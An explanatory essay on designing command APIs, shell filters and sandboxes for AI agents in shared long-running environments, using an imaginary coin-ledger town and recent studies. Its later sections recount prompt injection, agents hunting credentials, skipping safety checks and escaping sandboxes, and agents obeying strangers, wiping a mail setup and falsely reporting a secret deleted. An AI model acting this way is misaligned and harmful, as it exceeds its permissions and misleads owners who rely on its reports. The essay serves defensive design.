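# Command APIs, Shell Access and Sandboxes for AI Agents in Shared, Long-Running Environments

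## How agents act on a shared environment, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Many agents stop after one task, but others run in groups for days or months in a shared environment. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in charge of the jobs, shops and prices of a simulated lakeside district in Nepal and ran it for up to 26 simulated weeks. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns side by side for 15 days of real time, each with a town hall, a public billboard and rules that the agents could change by vote.

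In a persistent multi-agent environment, the environment's state and the agents' memories outlast any single task or session. The designer must decide whether agents act on the environment through a short list of approved commands, a shell (the text interface through which people and programs give commands to an operating system), or something in between. An interface that allows more actions lets agents do more useful work, but it also gives them more ways to damage the shared environment and leak private information.

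### How text becomes action

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, describes how this text becomes an action. The programmer first sends the model a list of operations, known as tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model includes a request in its reply, which is a small structured record containing the tool's name and a value for each argument. The programmer's application reads the record, runs the operation (a database query or a file write, for example) and sends the output back in the next message. The model often replies with another request, and the loop normally ends when a reply contains none. The model receives a tool's description and results, but never the code behind it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes the same arrangement for the models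 it hosts.

Every action therefore passes through a program separate from the model, and that program can enforce firm limits. An instruction such as "never spend more than ten coins" makes the model less likely to request a larger purchase, but a check in the program can block the purchase altogether. Akkil and colleagues designed their towns to enforce rules this way. An agent can vote only while it is in the town hall, and a call from anywhere else fails "regardless of what the agent reasons or asserts".

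The loop handles narrow and broad tools the same way, since each tool has a name, takes arguments and returns a result. A programmer might define a tool that pays a neighbour by moving money between two accounts. Anthropic also publishes a ready-made tool called bash, which runs shell commands and can do whatever the computer account it runs under can do.

### From a short list of commands to an open shell

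The narrowest interface in common use is a command API, which gives the agent a fixed set of named operations with typed arguments. The operator writes the code that carries out each operation, and the agent can request nothing else. Regmi and colleagues gave their agents 19 actions, including `buy_food`, `set_price`, `start_shift` and `pay_agent`, but none that would let an agent simply double its bank balance. A command API can also be large. Akkil and colleagues gave the agents in their towns more than 120 tools, many of them available only in certain places or with another agent's consent. However, one of those tools runs Python code that the agent has written, so the set is not strictly a command API. Agents can also propose new tools and vote them into the catalogue.

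With a filtered shell, the agent writes shell text, and a shell command filter reads it and decides whether the shell may run it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has such a filter. Its user can write rules that allow commands that begin with `git log`, refuse those that begin with `git push`, and require approval for others.

In a restricted interpreter, the agent writes a program that can use loops, variables and conditions, but the language runtime lets it affect the world only through approved commands. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a similar pattern called code-then-execute. Asked to send today's schedule to the boss, the model writes a program that reads the calendar, has a second model with no tools format the text, and emails the result. Because the model writes the program before the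 calendar is read, text in the calendar can't add steps to it, though a hostile entry can still change the wording of the email.

A sandbox lets an agent run any program, but in an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network it can reach. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code contrasts this with filtering by permission rules, which the agent software applies before a tool runs. The operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on the command and every process it starts, whatever the command tries to do. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, programs in Claude Code's sandbox can read files but write only inside the project folder, and they have no network access by default.

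The widest interface is a shell with open network access. The agent can run any code and send traffic out of the environment (egress) to any address. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study of agents with roughly this level of access.

This order is based on what the designer intends to permit. A filtered shell limits an agent only while its filter works. A command that gets past the filter runs with ambient authority, which means it has the permissions of the account it runs under, regardless of the agent's task. If the shell is not inside a sandbox, those permissions can be broader than a sandboxed agent's.

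Narrow command sets also have drawbacks, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe for an assistant that sorts a user's files. With full shell access, the assistant can in principle handle every request, including vague ones like "find all tax-related PDF files". But it might also delete many files by accident, and a malicious sentence in any file it reads might lead it to run an attacker's code. A hard-coded set of commands protects it from such sentences, but whoever designs the commands then has to do most of the work, and the assistant loses most of its ability to handle vague requests.

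### Two meanings of "allowlist"

An allowlist is a list of what the operator permits; the system refuses everything else. People use the word for both command APIs and shell command filters, which makes it easy to miss a large difference between them.

Suppose a list of commands has one entry, `find`. In a command API, `find` is a function that the operator wrote. It takes a file name and optionally a folder, and returns matching paths. The command grammar, the formal rules that define a valid command, allows only those two arguments. A request to find files and then delete them is meaningless rather than forbidden, because no code exists to carry it out.

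A filter treats `find` as the first word of a line of text that will go to a shell. With the right options, the standard `find` program can also delete files, write files and start other programs. The shell adds its own programming language, with variables, nested commands and several ways to write the same thing. The filter checks only the text, so its decision is correct only if it interprets the line exactly as the shell will. Claude Code handles the dangerous options of `find` separately and prompts the user when one appears, but someone had to identify those options and would have to do the same for every program on the list. In its manual for Claude Code, Anthropic calls patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments "fragile" and says that a rule refusing a program by name is not a security boundary around it. Anthropic directs users to the sandbox for limits that must hold.

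A careless operator can lose the advantage of a command API, for instance by writing code that pastes an agent's argument into a shell command. The agent is then writing shell text again, and the operator may not notice.

### What time and company add

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, points out how much safety reasoning depends on agents forgetting. If an agent resets after each task, a designer can judge each task separately and consider the agent well behaved if its instructions are clean and its actions authorised. That argument fails once stored state can shape or authorise later actions. A saved password can keep giving an agent access long after its owner meant that access to end. A false note written into an agent's memory during an ordinary conversation can take effect weeks later, when whoever planted it has gone.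 Checking the current instructions will not catch these problems, because their source is in the stored state.

Agents in these environments often reread stored records. Those of Akkil and colleagues have a log that records events automatically, diaries that each agent writes and consults, and files on their relations with one another. It is less clear how much such memories affect ordinary behaviour. When Regmi and colleagues deleted their agents' memories in matched runs, they detected no change in any of the economic outcomes they measured, while replacing the underlying model changed all of them. However, those outcomes are totals and averages over a whole town, and a single planted note can cause harm without changing them.

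The environment also persists. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) follows 50 agents that write their own memories, and each action changes the environment for the other agents. If someone makes a wrong entry in a shared ledger on Tuesday, every trade on Wednesday starts from that error, even among agents that remember nothing.

Agents in a shared environment also share services such as databases, message channels and software package servers. They can use these services for purposes other than the intended ones, as when agents used a shared package server at OpenAI as a message board. Agents also take in each other's writing as input, so anyone who controls one agent can send input to all the others.

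### Integrity and exfiltration

Two kinds of damage matter most in a shared environment. The first is a loss of integrity. The *integrity* entry in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists about twenty definitions. The one that fits best requires data to be "modified only in a specified and authorized manner". A shared environment has integrity if its state changes only in the ways the rules permit. Engineers often express these rules as invariants, which are statements about the state that must stay true after every action. Regmi and colleagues tested one invariant by comparing the total money in the system with a separate sum of all the agents' balances. The two matched at all 41,328 recorded moments across 91 runs.

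An environment can keep its integrity and still produce bad outcomes. In the same simulation, no agent broke a rule, yet a twelvefold rise in tourist arrivals multiplied business revenue by 4.6 and barely changed wages.

The second kind of damage is exfiltration. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, defines it in NIST's words as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". Where many agents share one system, the wrong recipient may be another agent inside it, so the definition has to be widened slightly to cover moving data to anyone who should not have it. The data can travel in an ordinary message or through a covert channel, which passes information through something not meant to carry it, such as the exact amounts of a series of small payments. A secret can leak without any record changing, so a system that prevents every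 unauthorized change to its ledger may still leak all of the ledger's contents.

### Three sources of harmful action

Agents sometimes cause harm by honest mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal log of agent incidents, describes a case in which a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have been someone else's. This kind of error is easy to make in a shared environment, because an agent can mistake a common resource for its own.

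The second source is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads as data makes it follow someone else's instructions. *OpenLife* (2026), an account of long-running autonomous agents, describes a mild case. An agent called liv received an unsolicited email containing an API key (a password for programs) and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The second figure is more relevant to an environment that runs for months.

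A command API does not by itself stop an agent from being fooled. The file assistant with hard-coded commands was immune because its model never received the contents of the files. An agent that must read messages from others in its environment lacks this protection, and the command list can only limit what it does after reading them.

The third source is an agent that pursues its goal by means nobody approved. Anthropic's log includes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials, and one that reran a failed deployment with a flag that skipped the safety check. Claude models have also escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager and distinguishes it from that of a misaligned model with its own goal, which the company said it was not seeing in practice when it described the log. The distinction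 matters less for containment, because in both cases the agent takes a route that its owner would have refused. By Anthropic's account, better models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions, including through gaps that nobody thought to close.

Owners can also direct their agents to do harm, and other owners in a shared environment need protection from that too. A limit in the interface applies regardless of why an agent made a request. For example, code that rejects overdrafts blocks them whether they result from a mistake, a planted message or a scheme.

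### An example town

Ten agents share a small imaginary town, each working for a different human owner. One is a baker, one a carpenter, one a clerk, and so on. They sell each other goods and services, and the town runs for months without a reset. It resembles the towns of Akkil and colleagues, which also had ten agents each, as well as a currency and town meetings, according to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026).

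The town's coin ledger is a shared record of how many coins each agent holds. Every agent began with 100 coins, so the town has 1,000. Under the rules, this total never changes, no balance falls below zero, and only the agent holding a coin can spend it. The square has a public notice board that every agent can read and post on. Each post shows its author's name and stays up until the author takes it down.

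Each agent also has a private memory file, which it writes itself and rereads every morning. Under the rules, no other agent may open it. Only the clerk's file contains a secret key to its owner's account with a payment service outside the town. The owner put the key there so that the clerk could pay a bill when asked.

The ledger, the board and the ten memory files are stored on one computer. The agents might access them through a few commands for paying, posting, reading the board and keeping notes, or each agent might have a shell on that machine.

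## How a fixed set of commands protects the shared state

Suppose the operator of the example town lets the agents act only through commands. Four are enough to show how this works. `look` shows an agent the notice board or its own purse, `say` sends a private message, `give` pays another agent, and `post` puts a notice on the board. (A working town would also need commands for keeping notes and taking down posts.) The command grammar fits in a few lines:

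```
command = "look" place
        | "say" agent text
        | "give" agent amount
        | "post" text
place   = "board" | "purse"
agent   = "baker" | "carpenter" | "clerk" | ...  (ten names)
amount  = a whole number from 1 to 1000
text    = up to 500 characters in quotation marks
```

Real shared worlds use the same design on a larger scale. SpaceMolt is a persistent online space game whose players are AI agents, each limited to one action per 10-second tick. According to SpaceMolt's *Game Clients*, agents can call 67 game commands as tools.

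### One command from request to record

The baker owes the carpenter for a shelf and sends `give carpenter 30`. The town's server, the program that stores the ledger and carries out commands, first parses the line by matching it against the grammar. The line matches the rule for `give`, with the carpenter as receiver and 30 as the amount. A line such as `delete ledger` matches no rule, so the server returns an error.

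The server then checks the types of the arguments. The amount, 30, passes because it is a whole number in the permitted range. If the server accepted negative amounts, the baker could take the carpenter's coins with `give carpenter -30`, because subtracting −30 from the baker's balance adds 30 to it.

Next, the server identifies the caller from the connection that carried the request. It treats that caller as the payer, so the grammar has no field for naming one, and the baker can't write a command that spends the clerk's coins. However, someone who steals the credential behind the connection can bypass this protection. SpaceMolt identifies each agent by a password and warns agents that anyone who obtains it can steal their ship, credits and items. Keeping the credential in the software that runs the agent's loop is safer, because no message can trick the model into revealing a password it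 never sees.

The server now checks whether this agent may use `give` at all (permission) and whether the current state allows this payment (preconditions). Every agent in the town may pay others, and the baker has 100 coins, so the payment can go ahead. Some environments build preconditions into the menu of actions. In the survival game of *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), "Give" appears only while a teammate has an active request for a resource. A menu can be out of date by the time the model responds, so the server should check again when the command arrives.

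To apply the payment, the server must lower the baker's balance to 70 and raise the carpenter's to 130. A crash between these two changes would destroy 30 coins, so the server puts both in a database transaction, which applies either all of its changes or none. Finally, the server logs the caller, the command and the result in a record that no command can edit, and sends the baker a confirmation that the payment went through.

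Later the baker sends `give clerk 80`. The command parses, the types are right, and the baker is allowed to pay the clerk. But the baker has only 70 coins, so the precondition fails. The server changes no balances, logs the refusal and returns the reason, which the baker's model can use to choose a smaller amount.

Lost replies need separate treatment. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) warns that agents that retry after a timeout can repeat an action and corrupt the state. If the server pays the carpenter but its reply never arrives, the baker may send the command again and end up paying 60 coins. The town's total would still be correct, so auditing it would not reveal the error. The paper proposes a wrapper around each tool that checks whether the action has already taken effect and retries only when that is safe. Another common remedy is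 to give each request a unique number and have the server ignore numbers it has already handled.

### Why the number of coins cannot change

This pipeline lets the operator prove by induction that an invariant holds after any sequence of commands the agents could send. The operator first shows that the invariant holds at the start, then that each command preserves it, meaning that if the invariant holds before the command runs, it also holds afterwards. The invariant therefore holds after one command, after two, and so on without limit.

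Take the invariant that the town has 1,000 coins. Let $b_i$ be the balance of agent $i$ and let $T = b_1 + \dots + b_{10}$. At the start, every balance is 100 and $T = 1000$. The commands `look`, `say` and `post` don't touch balances, and neither does a refused command. If agent $i$ gives $n$ coins to a different agent $j$, the two new balances are $b_i - n$ and $b_j + n$, and the new total is

$$T' = T - b_i - b_j + (b_i - n) + (b_j + n) = T.$$

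Every command preserves the total, so the town still has 1,000 coins after any sequence of commands. The same method shows that no balance falls below zero, because only a payer's balance falls and the server refuses the payment unless $n \le b_i$.

The proof holds no matter who chose the commands or why. The total stays at 1,000 even if all ten agents conspire to create money, or if the operator replaces their models with far more capable ones. Regmi and colleagues' audit of their simulated economy could cover only the states that arose in their 91 runs, whereas a proof also covers states that no run has reached.

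However, the operator gets only the invariants that someone thought to state. A constant total does not rule out theft, because an agent could take another's coins by paying it a negative amount, and the total would stay the same. The rule that only an agent holding a coin can spend it needs a separate proof that a balance falls only when its owner is the caller, and that proof would fail if amounts could be negative. Secrecy needs a different kind of argument, because `look` changes nothing and so preserves all these invariants, whatever it reveals.

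The proof also requires the set of commands to stay fixed. In the towns of Akkil and colleagues, agents can vote to add tools to the catalogue, and each new tool would need its own check against every invariant. The proof becomes much harder when commands can grant permissions, because no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether some sequence of commands will give an agent a right it did not have at the start. The example town avoids this problem because none of its four commands changes permissions.

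### Where the proof can fail

The proof assumes that the code does what the equation describes. It covers only payments to a *different* agent, but the grammar also allows `give baker 30` from the baker. Suppose the code reads both balances, writes the payer's balance minus 30, and then writes the receiver's balance plus 30. When the baker pays itself, both balances are the same record, so the server reads 100 twice, writes 70, and then overwrites it with 130. The baker has created 30 coins and can do it again. An extra precondition that the payer and receiver must differ prevents this, but someone has to notice the problem first.

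The proof also assumes that every change to the ledger goes through the four commands. The ledger is a file on a computer, so an agent with a shell on that computer and permission to write to the file could set its balance to any number. A faulty maintenance script could also write wrong balances.

Simultaneous commands can break the proof even when the code for each command is correct. Suppose every agent has 100 coins and the baker sends two payments of 60 at the same moment, one to the carpenter and one to the clerk. The server starts both payments, and each reads the baker's balance as 100, finds it sufficient and writes 40. The carpenter and the clerk now have 160 each, and the town has 1,060 coins. Programmers call this a race. Limiting each agent to one command at a time would not prevent all races, because the clerk might pay the baker just as the baker pays the carpenter, and one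 new balance for the baker would overwrite the other.

Races like this are common when agents share data without coordination. In a small test in *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to one shared record, and some of their work silently disappeared in all 20 trials. One standard remedy is to give each record a version number and refuse any write based on an old version, so the agent must read the record again. Khan tested such checks in three storage systems, including PostgreSQL and Redis. The checks refused 427,308 conflicting writes and allowed no silent overwrites.

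These checks protect the records but don't ensure that the contents make sense. When Khan had several agents write a shared text, an AI judge found contradictions in every text written with the checks on and in 85.6% of those written with them off. The checks had preserved every agent's contribution, including the ones that contradicted each other.

The server can prevent races in the coin ledger by handling payments one after another. Each payment takes milliseconds, so nobody will notice the wait. A race that spans several commands is much harder to prevent, because an agent may think for minutes between reading something and acting on it.

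*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from a live computing cluster. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Another had to set up a trial copy of one of those services, using the same version as the service. The repair agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the second agent read the version number before the repair. Both agents did their tasks properly and reported success, but the cluster ended up with a trial copy of the faulty version, ready to receive users. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have had the correct version.

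Database engineers call a set of simultaneous tasks serializable if running them one at a time, in some order, would have produced the same outcome. In ten workloads that Lyu and colleagues designed to create conflicts, uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. The classic remedies fixed the errors but gave little or no speedup from working in parallel. When agents locked whatever they read or wrote until their task was done, they often ended up waiting for one another in a circle, and the work went only 1.04 times as fast as running one agent at a time. When agents worked freely and started over after a conflict, they were slower than running one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). *Atomix* (2026) describes the same dilemma: locking each call separately leaves the state unprotected between reading, planning and writing, while locking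 a whole workflow holds up unrelated work.

Lyu and colleagues' own system notifies an agent when something it has read has changed, and the agent decides what to redo. The success rate was within 5% of that of one-at-a-time execution, and the system ran 1.4 times as fast. But the guarantee depends partly on the model's judgement, and an inexpensive model misjudged whether a change mattered in 5% of trials. An integrity proof that must hold whatever the agents do therefore cannot depend on this step.

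In simple cases, a command API can also make the agent's assumption part of the command. Suppose the baker sees a shelf offered on the board for 30 coins, thinks for a minute and pays, but the carpenter has meanwhile sold the shelf to the clerk. The payment is valid, but the baker gets no shelf. A `buy` command that names the offer and the price would let the server check that the offer is still open and move the coins in a single step. The operator has to foresee which assumptions matter, which is easier for a shop than for open-ended work.

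### Valid form and permitted action

Software can force a model's output to fit a grammar by blocking, at each step, every next token that would break the rules. This prevents spelling mistakes and missing arguments, but a well-formed command may still not be allowed. `give clerk 80` is well formed even if the baker has only 70 coins, so the server must check the caller and the current state when the command arrives.

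Designers can also state the rules in the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in an online game, uses its system prompt to instruct agents to call exactly one tool in every response. In *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the software around the game-playing agents enforces similar limits by rejecting actions outside the game's permitted controls. A capable model may behave the same either way when the rules are this simple. The difference grows when there are many rules and they depend on what has already happened.

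In *Authoring for Living Worlds*, Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026) wanted language models to write scenes for several actors in the game world of *GTA San Andreas*. A scene is a graph of events, such as sitting down or handing someone a drink, with constraints on their order. A simulation engine plays the graph as a film, but only if every action is possible when its turn comes. An actor can't sit down twice without standing up in between, and can't put down something they never picked up.

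Their first system took GPT-5 through six stages, from the concept to the detailed scene. The prompts stated the relevant rules word for word, with about 3,800 lines of rules, examples and data at the last stage alone, and the software retried up to three times if the output was malformed. Of 50 stories, 45 produced a complete graph, but none of the graphs would run. In 21 of the 45, an actor broke a rule about their current state, for instance by sitting down while already seated. Eight used action names that were slightly wrong, such as "LookAtWatch" for "LookAtTheWatch". Other scenes called for a laptop in a living room that didn't have one.

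The second system moved the rules into more than 30 tools. When a model places an actor at a desk, the software marks the seat as taken and offers only the actions that are now possible. If the model tries something else, the tool rejects it and returns the reason. A chain of actions enters the story only when the model commits the whole chain, so abandoned attempts don't change the story. With this system, Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, produced runnable scenes for 20 of 25 stories. The other five failed because the simulation engine crashed or stalled, not because rules were broken. Cudlenco and colleagues conclude that the model should decide what should happen, while "a programmatic backend should decide what is allowed to happen".

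The model still produced non-trivial scenes under the rules. Each story came from an existing graph that was withheld from the model, so the researchers could compare the new events with the originals. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the new scenes scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.55 for random scenes of the same type.

The agents that did better used the weaker model, so a better model does not explain the gap. But they could also explore the world before planning and correct themselves after a refusal, and no test separated those advantages from the enforcement itself. Newer models would probably break fewer rules in the staged version too. More importantly, the experiment did not measure how well the checks hold up against an attacker. Nobody tried to trick the agents or find a gap in the tools, and there was no secret to steal. The experiment does show that checks in the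 environment can keep a complicated shared state valid when instructions in a prompt don't.

### Keeping hostile text away from the choice of command

Server-side checks protect the ledger from the agents but do little to protect an agent from hostile text it reads. Two of the patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe address this by controlling when the model can see such text.

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one or more predefined commands and doesn't receive the results. A customer service assistant might choose between fetching a link to the customer's last order and sending them to the page for changing a password. Text in the order database can't affect the choice, because the model never reads it. However, the model also can't look something up and use the result to choose its next command. The file assistant with hard-coded commands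 follows this pattern.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model sees the results of its calls, but only after it has committed to a fixed list of them. As with code-then-execute, hostile text can't add a step but can still influence the arguments. If the file assistant commits to two commands that look harmless, `find` and `mv` (which moves files), an instruction hidden in a file could still cause it to search for sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. The pattern also suits some tasks badly, since the right second step often depends on what the first one finds.

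Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider two other designs for the same assistant. Asking the user to approve each command would interrupt them constantly, often with commands that most people don't understand, and an attacker could make a harmful command look innocent. A better design has a separate model, without tools, read each file and give only a narrow answer, such as yes or no to "is this tax-related?". A malicious file can then at worst cause the assistant to misfile it. This works when the task can be split into small questions with short answers.

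The baker could use some of these patterns. Before reading the board, it might plan to buy flour from the cheapest seller for at most 10 coins. A separate model would then extract a single number, the price, from each offer. A hostile post could still win the sale with a false price, but it could not make the baker send anyone a message. The baker would also miss any opportunity it had not planned for, such as a neighbour's offer to share an oven. An agent that is supposed to respond to its neighbours can therefore use these patterns for only part of its day.

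### What a correct command set still permits

Suppose one agent posts a notice asking everyone to send it 50 coins for repairs after a flood that never happened, and the baker pays. The command is well formed, the baker owns the coins, and the total is still 1,000. Checking the ledger cannot establish whether the flood was real. The operator could limit the loss by capping payments at 20 coins a day, which would give the town a new provable invariant, but the cap would also block an honest purchase of a 30-coin shelf.

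The text arguments of `say` and `post` are another gap, because the grammar limits only their length. A message can contain a lie, a secret or instructions that another agent will follow. Fixing the sequence of commands in advance does not remove this risk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email assistant that plans its actions in advance and then replies to an attacker. Hidden instructions in the attacker's email could make it gather extra information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. The town's operator could replace free text with forms, so that a post contained only an item and a price, but then the agents could no longer discuss anything the forms did not cover.

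Commands that are safe individually can also be harmful in combination. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden outcome together even when neither can reach it alone. Suppose the operator gives the carpenter a command for ordering timber from a supplier outside the town, with a space for comments. The clerk can read its secret key but can't send anything out of the town. With one `say`, it could pass the key to the carpenter, who can't read the key directly but could send it out in a comment on an order.

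Security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, as Spera acknowledges. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, drawn from public benchmarks, and found that 42.6% contained a step that required two or more earlier results together. This figure does not measure how often such joint dependencies are dangerous.

Spera's result is compatible with the coin proof, in which safe commands did produce a safe system. The coin proof covers one property of the whole ledger and every command that any agent can send. The failure Spera describes arises when someone reviews each agent separately and assumes that the combined system is therefore safe. An operator who wants to keep the key inside the town has to trace it through every agent and every command that could carry it.

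*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes enforceable rules about where data may flow and when agents may call each tool, and accepts that agents would lose some autonomy and usefulness. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a system. Their example is an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches public figures, summarises both and emails the summary to a mailing list. Each call is permitted, but together they leak salaries. In their system, every piece of data has a list of destinations it may reach. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only to destinations on all of their lists. If salaries may appear only on the user's screen, the same limit applies to any summary that draws on them, so the system blocks the email.

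In tests by Jiang and colleagues with 56 attack tasks and five models, the system cut the share of successful attacks from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%. The agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. The results depended heavily on how the operator described the data and tools. In one comparison, the system blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but only 27.3% when the descriptions were naive. The system must also be able to track data as it moves between tools. Some of the attacks that still succeeded passed data through scripts and shell commands, where the system could not track it.

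## What shell access and code execution add to the risk

A shell accepts named commands with arguments, as a command API does, and an ordinary Linux machine has hundreds of them. A shell is also a general programming language. An agent can use it to store results in variables, repeat a step until some condition holds, and feed the output of one program into the next. The agent can also write text to a file and run that file as a new program. This lets it run anything it can write, so removing individual commands achieves little. If the operator removes the standard program for deleting files, the agent can write its own in a line or two of Python.

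The proof for the coin ledger covered four commands, one at a time. The same method could cover four hundred with more work, but it can't cover a shell, because nobody can check every program an agent might write.

The same freedom also makes shells useful. In the two-week study by Shapira and colleagues, when an agent called Ash's usual mail program stopped responding, the agent tried another tool on its machine and got its email working again. If Ash had been limited to a fixed set of mail commands that all relied on the broken program, it would have had to wait for its owner to repair that program.

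### Permissions that come with the account

Every program that an agent starts from a shell runs with ambient authority, so even a small task gets the account's full permissions.

GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, a guide for people who run coding agents on their own computers, shows how much a shell adds to what an agent can access. The agents' tools for reading and editing files work only inside the current project and skip files on its ignore list, which programmers often use to keep passwords out of shared code. But the agents also have a shell, and shell commands can reach files outside the project and files on the ignore list. They can also read all but three of the session's environment variables, the named settings that a shell passes to the programs it starts. These variables often include passwords for other services. Shell commands can also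 send requests over the network.

The limits on the file tools still prevent some accidents, such as an edit to the wrong project, but they don't protect a password file from an agent that opens it through the shell. GitLab warns that an attacker who takes control of such an agent could steal any data on the computer and use exposed credentials to enter other systems.

Suppose all ten agents in the example town have shells that run under one account. The baker's owner asks it to delete some old notes, and the baker writes a short script. The script needs only one file, but it can open all ten memory files, including the clerk's with the secret key, as well as the ledger and the notice board. Any of them could be damaged by a mistake in the script, or by a line the baker adds to it after reading a malicious post on the notice board.

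### Why no checker can judge every program

Rice's theorem limits how well an operator can keep a shell safe by having software inspect each program before it runs. The theorem covers any property of what programs do when they run, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others don't. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice, who published the theorem in 1953, proved that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

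To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever overwrite the ledger. Someone could take any pure calculation, add a last line that overwrites the ledger, and hand the result to the checker. This program overwrites the ledger only if the calculation finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether it finishes. But Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. The perfect checker therefore can't exist. (Strictly, these theorems are about computers with unlimited memory. For a real computer an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but it would take far too long to be of any use.)

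A checker can still approve only the programs it can show to be harmless. For example, it might approve only programs that have no loops and that write only to files named in their text, excluding the ledger. No program it approves will overwrite the ledger, but it will also refuse a harmless script that renames a folder of photographs by date, because that script needs a loop and works out the file names as it runs. Relaxing the rules lets in more harmless programs but makes the checker harder to get right.

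The text of a program often isn't enough to tell whether running it would do harm. For example, a command to delete `notes.txt` is harmful if the notes belong to the clerk rather than to the agent that runs it.

People can still verify particular programs despite the theorem. The town's operator had only four short ones to verify and had written them all. The theorem also applies only to predictions made before a program runs. The town's server doesn't need to predict whether the baker will overspend, because it compares the amount with the balance when the payment arrives. An operating system can likewise refuse a file write when a program attempts it, which is the principle behind sandboxes.

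### How one line of text breaks the coin ledger

Suppose the ledger is a text file with one line for each agent, and the baker has a shell and permission to write to that file. One command is enough to make the baker rich:

```
sed -i 's/^baker .*/baker 5000/' ledger.txt
```

This replaces the baker's line with a new one that gives its balance as 5,000. The server's checks never run, because the request never reaches the server. If agent $i$ overwrites its own balance $b_i$ with some number $x$, the town's total changes from $T$ to

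$$T' = T - b_i + x,$$

which equals $T$ only if $x = b_i$. Here the total rises from 1,000 to 5,900. Every later `give` will preserve the wrong total, just as it preserved the right one, and the server's log will have no entry that explains the change.

An agent can also do damage by accident without changing the total number of coins. Suppose the carpenter finds what looks like a corrupted ledger on Wednesday evening and restores Tuesday's copy. The balances add up to 1,000, so an audit of the total finds nothing wrong. But the restore erased Wednesday's payments, so everyone who bought something that day has both the goods and the coins.

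Both cases depend on permission to write to the file. The operator could run the server under a dedicated account, make that the only account that can change the ledger, and give each agent a separate account. An agent with a shell would then have to use `give` to move coins. The proof would hold again, provided the operating system enforces the permissions and no agent gains access to root, the Linux administrator account, which can change any file.

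### Six agents with unrestricted shells

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues deployed six agents with unrestricted shell access and gave some of them root access from the start through `sudo`, a command that runs other commands as root. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat channels, lasting memory, tools and a scheduler. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a cloud provider's hardware, with 20 GB of storage. The agents could rewrite any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. They had email accounts and talked to people and each other on Discord, a group chat service.

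Every agent had an owner, but for two weeks twenty researchers could talk to the agents and try to break them. The researchers found at least ten serious security breaches and wrote up eleven case studies. Five of the case studies depended on what the agents could do to their own machines.

The best-known incident began when a researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the matter secret. Ash then mentioned on Discord that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. Its mail program had no command for that, so Ash suggested several alternatives, including resetting the whole account, and did the reset after she confirmed. This wiped the mail setup on Ash's machine, and the owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website.

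Agents also took orders from people who didn't own them. Doug and Mira listed directories, created and moved files, and revealed file contents at a researcher's request, though this served no purpose for their owner. Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine of them. The server in the example town ties each command to the connection it came from, but here the operating system received every command from the agent's account, whoever had asked for it. A stranger who could persuade the agent could therefore use all of its permissions. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

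In another case a researcher took over Ash by changing a Discord display name to match the owner's. Ash noticed the mismatched user ID in the channel where they had already been talking, and refused. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the name. It then overwrote the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

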